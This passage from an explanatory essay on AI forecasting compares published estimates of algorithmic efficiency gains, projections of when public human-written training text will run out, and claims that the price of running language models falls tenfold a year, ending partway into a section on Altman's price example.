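The figure of 3x a year comes mainly from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Instead of retraining old designs, they collected published results and ran some evaluations of their own, which gave them usable data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The results show how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a collection often used for such tests. They fitted an equation for the prediction error, or loss:

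loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the time in years since a base date. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates *n* and *d* describe how quickly better algorithms make each parameter and each token more useful. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls at a rate of *n* + *d* and halves every ln 2/(*n* + *d*) years.

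Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. In the published conference paper, they gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months falls inside that interval, but the 32 months implied by Cotra's and Davidson's assumption does not.

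The central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that their data contained no gain even half that large. They also found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

A second method uses test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and on a term *b* for the quality of its algorithms:

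C = k × ln(F) + b

If *b* rises by *Δb* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating *k* requires models that differ in size but not in training method, and enough data was available for only three such families, all from Meta. On average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

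| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Efficiency gain a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

The full range is therefore 1x to 50x. A small *k* means extra compute improves a model only a little, so algorithms account for more of the observed progress in the equation. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value, and they trusted it less, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

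The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

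| Estimate | What it measures | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 8.4 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | test scores of the most capable models | 6x | about 4.6 months |
| MIRI | compute needed to catch up, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2 to 3 months |

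*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree much better, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but they are not three measurements of the same thing. The first comes from Epoch AI's work on predicting text, the second is a guess by Amodei, and the third is inferred from falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

### Why the estimates differ so much

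The choice of performance target affects the result. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes algorithms look less important because early models can reach it with somewhat more compute. If the target is hard enough, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it, and algorithms would then appear to account for nearly all the progress.

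Alexander explains Cotra's low estimate by arguing that matching AlexNet was easy, while the frontier was hard and left more room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown's check gives this explanation little support, since the harder ResNet-50 target produced almost the same halving time. The statistical method seems to matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also studied image recognition, but they fitted an equation to many models' results instead of retraining them to one target, and got a halving time of 9 months.

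The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, which excludes later training and techniques such as prompting a model to reason in steps. Test scores of finished models include those gains, along with the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute that Epoch AI credits to reasoning training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. Part of this gain requires extra compute outside training, because reasoning models use more compute each time they answer.

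MIRI's figure is for catching up, which can be easier than leading. A follower knows that the target is reachable and may be able to train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). The Rosetta Stone analysis left out distilled models for this reason. Developers may also tune later models to do well on tests that have become well known. Cotra needed to know how much further a leading developer could get with the same compute, so 16x to 60x can't simply replace the 1.3x in her model. But Hernandez and Brown also measured how little compute later models needed to match an old result, so the difference between catching up and leading doesn't explain the whole gap between their 1.7x and MIRI's figure.

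*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a further weakness in studies of published models. Developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are, and the data only partly capture that quality. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low, because some of the gains from those algorithms are attributed to compute. The estimate is too high if those developers train smaller models.

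In Whitfill's simulations, this bias changed the estimate by up to 4x in either direction. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, a summary of the same work, adds weak experimental evidence that the language model estimate was 9x too high. If the 9x error applies to the 22,000-fold total, the corrected total would be about 2,400-fold, or 2.4x a year over nine years, which is still much faster than Cotra assumed.

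Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. The equation Ho and colleagues fitted cannot separate the two, because cleaner text and a method that learns more from the same text both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

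### Scoring Cotra's and Davidson's inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander applied much of the comparison to Cotra's model as well. They reach different totals:

| Growth a year | Davidson, according to Crox | Epoch AI's figures, according to Crox | Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | Epoch AI's figures, according to Alexander |
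|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 1.9x | 4x | about 2.8x (implied) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3x | 3x | about 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | about 12x | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Both accounts agree about algorithms, so the difference lies in training compute. Alexander divides its growth into spending, FLOP per dollar and the length of training runs. He judges that Cotra and Davidson were close on the first two and left out the third. Crox worked from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which the share of world output spent on computing hardware grew 19% a year, the share of that hardware used for training grew 55%, and world output grew 3%. Together these give 1.9x a year. Hardware improved slowly in those settings, so Crox had to raise that rate to match Epoch AI's figures.

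Alexander gives the figure 3.6x twice, once as Epoch AI's figure for growth in training compute and once as the earlier forecasters' total for effective compute. This may be a coincidence, but if he took the second figure from the wrong row, the earlier forecasters' true total could be closer to Crox's 2.5x.

The two accounts also differ on how much of the error came from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the share is about three quarters by Alexander's figures, but only slightly more than half by Crox's. After five years, the forecast of effective compute would be about 230 times too low by Alexander's figures and about 2,500 times too low by Crox's. Alexander's conclusion that the model failed mainly on algorithms therefore depends on his more favourable figures for training compute. Record training compute has mostly grown 4x to 5x a year, so even a forecast of 2.8x a year was too low.

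When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from around 2040 to late 2034. Alexander also writes that the model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030 with Epoch AI's figures, but that date depends on a second change. Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's range of scenarios gave an average of 2030. The 2.5% assumption relies on a judgement about automation, which is much harder to check than a growth rate.

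Any score for the algorithm term is provisional. Most of the data behind the 3x figure come from before 2020, so they mainly show that Cotra could have chosen a better starting rate and are much weaker evidence of what happened after she wrote. The estimates for 2023 to 2025 are higher, but the range in the Rosetta Stone analysis is wide enough to include 1.3x.

### Gains that grow with compute

In all of these forecasts, algorithmic progress is a multiplier that rises with time and is the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most individual changes saved less than half of the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains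 would have predicted 21.7x. Combining gains from separate papers can therefore exaggerate progress.

In experiments with models of several sizes, modern transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss than the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. To reach a lower loss, which takes more compute, they needed 29 times less. Extrapolating each design's curve of loss against compute gives a gain of about 77x at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023. The transformer's advantage grew as developers trained larger models, without requiring any improvement to its design.

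The method of choosing a model's size had a similar but smaller effect. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on more parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

| Source of gain at 2023 compute levels | Factor |
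|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352x |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7x |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

This total corresponds to 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues find that the earlier estimate, 22,000x, is 6.5 times as large. But that estimate covered only 2014 to 2023. At the 2.83x a year they attribute to it, eleven years would give about 93,000x, nearly 30 times their own total for the same period. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements might explain some of the gap.

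For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reconstructed gain is about 20x over the same eleven years, or 1.3x a year, which is also the rate Cotra and Davidson assumed. EfficientNet needed about 10¹⁶ FLOP to match AlexNet, so Hernandez and Brown may have found slow progress partly because they measured it at a small scale. However, these experiments cover language and can't settle the question for images.

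The measured rate also depends on the design used for comparison. If developers train the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer with 4.1x more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so by that comparison algorithmic progress is zero. An efficiency trend measured against an old design can therefore continue even if researchers stop finding better designs.

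The evidence for this account comes from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters. The reconstruction extends their results across several orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope could change the total a lot. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. The experiments don't cover data quality or the reinforcement learning that has become important since 2023.

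If Gundlach and colleagues are right, forecasters can't project compute and algorithmic efficiency separately and then multiply them. In their example, the 63% annual efficiency gain comes entirely from larger training runs. If training compute only doubled each year, the same relation would give a gain of about 27%. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore reduce effective compute both by making training runs smaller and by shrinking the gains from algorithms.

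## Projected dates for running out of human-written text

Larger training runs usually need more text as well as more chips. Developers can order more chips, but they don't control how fast people write public text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated when training sets would grow as large as the supply of text, based on how much text existed, how fast it was accumulating, and how fast training sets were growing.

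"Will we run out of data?", published in 2022, gave mid-2024 as the median date for running out of high-quality text. A revision in June 2024 moved that date to 2028. The paper's page on the preprint server arXiv now opens on the revision, and the 2022 forecast is in version 1.

### Two stocks of text

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues made one estimate for text of any quality, which they called the low-quality stock, and another for the kind of text that developers prefer. For the first, they used five methods, whose results differ by a factor of about 1,500:

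| Method | Estimated stock (words) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| Websites that search engines index | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Popular platforms, scaled up to the whole internet | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Number of internet users, times what each one writes | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Everything people say or write that a device records | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Combined | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The 90% interval around the combined figure runs from 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ words. The paper rates the two methods that gave the highest estimates as the least reliable. It estimates that a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 10¹⁴ words, and that all technology companies together could get 10¹⁵. Reaching 10¹⁶ would take a worldwide effort over several years to record people's messages, phone calls and video meetings.

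"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2022) defined high-quality text as text that had passed some filter, such as peer review, a publisher's standards or the votes of many readers. To estimate how much existed, it looked at the sources used in three well-known training sets and the amount of text available from each. It put digitised books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers at 0.6 to 1 trillion, and public computer code at 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. It assumed that these three would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, as they did in existing ones, which gave a total of 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

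The amount of good text on the web was inferred from the supply of books, papers and code, not counted directly. This assumed that developers would keep mixing those sources with web text in the same proportions. A developer who found a way to train good models mostly on web text would have far more text to use.

Both stocks grow slowly. The low-quality stock depends on population, the share of people who are online and how much each of them writes, and it was growing by about 7% a year. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the high-quality stock grows with the world economy, at 4% to 5% a year.

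### Where the lines cross

The calculation resembles the one for the date when training runs exhaust a budget. If *S* is the stock of text, *D* the largest training set, and *g* and *s* the continuous growth rates of training sets and of the stock, they meet after

t = ln(S/D) / (g − s)

years. In October 2022 the largest language dataset had about 2 trillion words, and the size of such datasets had doubled every 15.8 months (interval 11.2 to 20.9), or grown 1.7x a year. That makes *g* 0.527. For high-quality text *s* is 0.044, so

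t = ln(9/2) / (0.527 − 0.044) = 1.50 / 0.483 = 3.1 years

and training sets reach the stock in late 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues also made a second projection, in which growth in training compute determines the size of datasets. According to DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, the best dataset size rises with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute should use twice the text. They did this because past dataset growth had relied on an unusually large rise in compute. Their accompanying post, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives medians and 90% intervals for both projections, with years in decimals, so that 2024.5 is the middle of 2024:

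| | Past growth of datasets continues | Growth follows projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The two projections are close for the first few years and then diverge, so they agree on when high-quality text will run out but differ by seven to eight years for other text.

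The published median date for running out of high-quality text, mid-2024, is more than a year earlier than a simple calculation from the headline figures gives. The calculation matches that date only if the stock is at the bottom of its estimated range, 4.6 trillion words. The published dates come from a probabilistic model with many uncertain inputs, so they needn't match exactly, and most of the gap disappears if the 2-trillion-word dataset was already a year old. The mismatch for images is harder to explain. The largest image dataset had 3 billion images, such datasets doubled in size every 41.5 months, and the median estimate of the stock was 4.4 trillion images. Even if no more images were ever uploaded, datasets growing at that rate wouldn't reach the size of the stock until 2059, 13 years after the published median. Villalobos and colleagues had spent less time on images and said they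 were less confident about them.

### Scoring the 2024 date

The forecast date varies, even within the 2022 paper. The median in its table is 2024, the abstract describes exhaustion as "likely before 2026", and the main findings give a range of 2023 to 2027. In 2024 the same researchers recalled their prediction as 2024, while O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*, recalled a 2026 cutoff. All of these dates except 2027 have passed.

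In spring 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at an average of 0.8 English words per token. By then the 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock, with its assumed growth, was about 9.6 trillion words. A training set therefore exceeded the central estimate of the stock within a few months of the forecast date. GPT-4's training set may have done so earlier. If the leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens is right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion words in 2022, although that total may count some text more than once.

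The median date was a good forecast of when training sets would reach the estimated stock of text, if anything slightly late. Villalobos and colleagues also projected that datasets would grow much more slowly after that point, but this didn't happen. Stanford HAI reports that leading models later trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Developers kept finding text because the estimate of the stock was far too low.

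A forecast from earlier in 2022 failed in the same way. The blogger nostalgebraist estimated that there was only enough high-quality text to train a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, if developers made the best use of their compute. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about twice as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla results recommend.

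Villalobos and colleagues did not say that progress would stop in 2024. They said their conclusions rested on "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in producing and using data would continue and that nobody would make major advances in using data efficiently. They might be wrong, they wrote, because of synthetic data (text that AI systems generate), better ways to pick good text out of bad, and learning from several kinds of data at once. The closest thing to a real forecast in the original work came from their poll of some of Epoch AI's staff, whose average answer was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, which is still 14 years away.

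Some accounts repeated the projection without its conditions. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo describes finding it in an edition of Stanford's AI Index as a forecast that high-quality language data would probably run out "sometime this year".

### How the stock grew to 300 trillion tokens

The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is the raw amount adjusted for quality and for the possibility of training on the same text repeatedly. The paper gives an 80% chance that models would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

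This time they estimated the size of the web directly, using Google's index. They calculated what share of the pages in a large web collection contained each of 100 words, then checked how many pages Google reported for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 200 million results, the index must hold about 200 billion pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

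They also found, to their surprise, that Google's index hadn't grown over the previous decade. Pages may disappear about as fast as people write new ones (most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year), or Google may keep its index at a fixed size.

Two research results account for most of the increase in the estimated high-quality stock, which was about 10 trillion tokens in the 2022 paper. Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web text could train models better than curated collections. The estimate therefore no longer tied the amount of high-quality web text to the supply of books and papers, and it rose fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can learn from the same text more than once. Nature (2024) reports that a model learned as much from training on a dataset four times as from training on the same amount of new text, though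 further repeats quickly became less useful. Allowing for repetition multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

The crossing formula shows roughly how far each change moved the date. By 2024 the researchers had training sets growing about 2.5x a year, compared with 1.7x in the original paper. With the stock growing 7% a year, the effects are:

| Change | Stock multiplied by | Delay with datasets growing 2.5x a year | Delay at the 2022 rate of 1.7x |
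|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 5 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
| Repeated passes | 2 to 5 | 0.8 to 1.9 years | 1.5 to 3.5 years |
| Both | 10 to 25 | 2.7 to 3.8 years | 5.0 to 7.0 years |

The projected date moved from mid-2024 to 2028, a delay of about three and a half to four years. If datasets had kept growing at their earlier pace, the same new text would have moved the date to between 2029 and 2031. Faster growth in demand reduced the delay by two to three years.

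The logarithm in the formula is also why even enormous new sources of text would delay the crossing only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and private messages each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both would bring the total, before any adjustment for quality, to about 3 quadrillion and postpone the crossing by a year and a half. They doubted that any developer could use this text, because training on private messages would badly violate people's privacy, much of the text is poor, and rival companies control different parts of it.

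Nature cites an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that by 2024 website owners had restricted crawlers' access to 20% to 33% of the tokens in the best and most-used web sources, up from less than 3% the year before. If similar restrictions removed a third of the whole stock of text, the projected date for running out would move forward by about six months.

### Overtraining

All of these dates assume that developers divide compute between model size and text to get the best model for their training budget. By the Chinchilla results, this means about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use more. A smaller model trained on more text costs more to bring to the same quality, but it is cheaper to run, which matters if millions of people will use it. Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, nearly 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. Researchers call this overtraining,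 and it makes the text run out sooner. News reports, including O'Brien's, sometimes use the word for repeated passes over the same text, which make the text last longer.

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. If *C* is the compute and *r* the number of tokens per parameter, the text needed is

D = √(rC/6)

For a given amount of compute, fivefold overtraining requires only √5, or 2.2, times as much text. When compute grows 4x to 5x a year, the text needed grows 2x to 2.2x a year, so fivefold overtraining brings the projected date forward by about a year, from 2028 to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much text and brings the date forward by about three years, to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues give these same dates for the two cases.

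The reason for considering hundredfold overtraining is a simple economic model, in which a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and selling its output. Customers buy more when the model is better or cheaper. If demand responds strongly enough, the most profitable choice can be to overtrain by up to 100 times. If it responds more weakly, the best choice stays close to the Chinchilla ratio, and the developer runs short of compute before text.

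The few disclosed figures suggest that developers overtrain their largest models less than their small ones. The compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38 per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla ratio. By the end of 2025, there was also no report of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens.

### Are training sets on course for 2028?

Villalobos told Nature at the end of 2024 that training sets had grown 100-fold since 2020, from hundreds of billions of tokens to tens of trillions. Epoch AI later estimated that training sets for leading language models grew 2.7x a year. If they grew 2.5x to 2.7x a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024, they would reach 80 to 90 trillion by February 2026, 150 to 180 trillion by October 2026, and 300 trillion during 2027, a little before the median projected date.

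Public data can't show whether training datasets kept growing at the projected rate. Stanford HAI's data, which run to February 2026, put the training sets of leading models at "tens of trillions" of tokens. That could mean anything from 20 trillion to 90 trillion, so growth could have stopped or continued at the full projected rate. The developers most likely to have the largest training sets no longer disclose their size.

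Training compute is a second way to check the projection. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP without overtraining, and they expected a run of that size in 2028. A rough estimate from press reports is that GPT-6 Astra used 6 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. If compute grows 4x to 5x a year from there, training runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP between early and late 2029. Reinforcement learning further delays the exhaustion of human-written text, because a growing share of training compute now goes into text that models produce.

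Epoch AI made a bolder claim in September 2025, that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. That year is less than three months away. For exhaustion to happen by then with a true stock near the middle of the estimated range, some developer would need to have trained on several times as much text as anyone is known to have used. If the stock is at the bottom of the range, 100 trillion tokens, a developer following the trend would have reached it by about the middle of 2026.

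Two other developments affect the supply, but neither changes the date much. An analysis by the company Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, found that AI systems had generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025. If this halves the growth of human-written text, the crossing comes less than two months earlier, because most of the stock already exists. AI-generated text could matter more by making good human text harder to find. Researchers have also become better at choosing training data. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, removed duplicates and selected text for quality, and got competitive results with far fewer tokens than other leading models needed. However, Olmo 3 scored 78% on a mathematics contest on which the leading models scored above 90%.

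### The argument over "peak data"

Some prominent developers say that the text has already run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as claiming that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", and reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined rejects this description and points out that almost all recent models learned from the public web.

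Taken literally, Musk's claim is much too strong. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that public and private text together come to about 3 quadrillion tokens, and models known to have trained on tens of trillions have seen at most a few per cent of that. He may have meant that xAI had used all the text that was easy to get and worth having, which outsiders can't check. Sutskever's phrase is easier to defend, because a peak need only mean that the supply has stopped growing quickly, and by every estimate it grows far more slowly than training sets did.

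Villalobos told Nature that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking, "or at least they don't e-mail me if they are." Longpre strongly suspected that the shortage was already starting to cause problems. OpenAI told the journal that it used public data, non-public data from partners, synthetic data and material from the AI trainers it employs.

Companies that say public text has run out may be trying to explain disappointing results or prepare investors for a new approach, and companies in the middle of copyright lawsuits have reasons to be vague about what they still need. Developers' purchases are better evidence. By 2024 they were signing deals for posts from the forum site Reddit and for news articles, and in May 2025 Amazon agreed to pay to use *The New York Times* in training. These deals show that some text is now scarce enough to have a price, but not that developers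 have used up the rest, since they might also pay for text that is recent, accurate or legally safe.

More recent arguments concern a different kind of data, step-by-step records of how people do their jobs. Developers now want models to do long tasks in many jobs, but hardly any such records exist. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that this kind of shortage will significantly slow the fastest scenarios for AI progress, in which AI systems automate AI research and then produce their own training data within months. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. But it expects AI systems that surpass human researchers to invent algorithms that learn from as few examples as a person does, so that a few months would be enough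 to collect the data. Both conclusions depend on whether such algorithms arrive, which has little to do with the size of the web.

### Text that models write

If human-written text runs short, developers can use models to generate more text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year, according to Nature. Epoch AI gives the same number but in tokens rather than words, which would be a fifth less text. Either way, a year's output was about as large as the biggest training sets of the time.

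Four years of output at that rate would add about half to a stock of 300 trillion tokens, but would delay running out by only around six months. Training on a model's own output can also make the next model worse. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compared this to photocopying a photocopy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that the company had experimented with generating lots of synthetic data, but that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model was to produce a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. O'Brien reports both remarks.

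Evidence since then on using synthetic text for pre-training has been mixed. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, but doesn't produce a better model. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had narrow tasks. Earlier research found that performance can collapse when synthetic text replaces human text, but later work found that keeping some human text prevents this.

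Synthetic data work better where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples, with no human solutions. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also generates far more text than people have to write. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, a ratio of roughly 100,000 to one. Epoch AI therefore expected the use of human-written data to grow more slowly, even if training compute kept rising.

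In the 2024 version of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up public text but find replacements before the shortage mattered, because spending on new methods would rise as text became scarce. They named synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and better use of each token as likely replacements. The shift to reasoning training supports their prediction about synthetic data. If that shift goes far enough, though, developers will never need 300 trillion tokens of human text, and the exhaustion projected for 2028 won't happen.

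Images and video are less certain as a replacement, partly because nobody knows how many tokens of text they are equivalent to. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues assumed that an image was worth about 30 tokens, roughly midway on a logarithmic scale between one estimate of three and the hundreds that image models use. On that basis, they thought the world's images and video wouldn't change their results much. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that such data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets from 10¹³ tokens of text.

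### Could anyone observe exhaustion?

*Position* (2024), the conference version of the revised paper, forecasts when models will train on datasets "roughly equal in size" to the stock of public text. A dataset can reach that size without using up the stock. Llama 3's training set was larger than the 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock, and much of the web remained unused. A future training set of 300 trillion tokens might contain synthetic text, private documents and video transcripts. It might also consist of 75 trillion different tokens used four times each, since the effective stock allows for repeated use.

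The estimated stock of text will also change, because it depends on what developers can use, and they learn to use more as text becomes scarce. The 2022 estimate was wrong by a factor of about 30, mainly because of research published within a year of it. The current estimate's interval spans a factor of ten, equal to nearly three years of growth in training sets. If a developer were found in 2028 to have trained on 300 trillion tokens, it would still be unclear whether the supply had run out, was about to, or would last until 2030.

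Running short of text would probably not stop progress suddenly either. A developer with plenty of chips and no more text can still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could provide gains equivalent to another 100-fold increase in well-balanced training compute, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more actual compute. They thought this could sustain progress for three to six more years, at a decreasing rate, before it levelled off.

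A shortage of text should, however, show up in how developers train models and what they spend money on. They should train their largest models on fewer tokens per parameter, reversing the trend of the early 2020s. They should also spend more on data relative to compute. In 2024 the leading companies spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a reversal would require data deals much larger than any publishers have announced.

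## Claims that the price of using a language model falls tenfold a year

A developer pays to train a model once and then pays to run it each time somebody uses it. Businesses that build on a model usually pay a price quoted per million tokens. Analysts track this price at fixed ability by picking a test score and recording, over time, the lowest price of any model that reaches it. If that price fell tenfold every year, it would halve every 3.6 months.

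Between November 2024 and March 2025 an investor, the head of OpenAI and Epoch AI each published a version of the claim.

### From $60 to six cents

Guido Appenzeller made the first version of this claim in *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and old price lists saved by the Internet Archive. He considered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, averaged the input and output prices where they differed, and found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42.

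When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, it cost $60 per million tokens and no other model matched its score. Three years later, the cheapest model to match it was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, which Together.ai hosted for $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price had fallen 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year.

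Appenzeller's claim mainly describes the past. He called the future rate "very hard to predict" and thought it might slow. He also warned that developers can train models to do well on MMLU. But he named the trend "LLMflation" and compared it with Moore's law, which made it easy to read as a forecast. a16z also benefits if founders expect AI to keep getting cheaper.

The fall had already slowed. According to the price history that Epoch AI published a few months later, the cheapest model at GPT-3's level cost $0.20 in December 2023, after falling 17x a year. Over the next ten months the price fell to $0.07, a rate of 3.5x a year, and no cheaper model had appeared by February 2025. The largest drops came early. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 in September 2022, and released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 six months later. OpenAI's pricing decisions therefore account for 30x of the 1,000x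 fall, and they came before any other seller at that level appears in Epoch AI's list.

### Altman's 150-fold example

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted, Altman contrasted this with Moore's law, which he put at 2x every 18 months. As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

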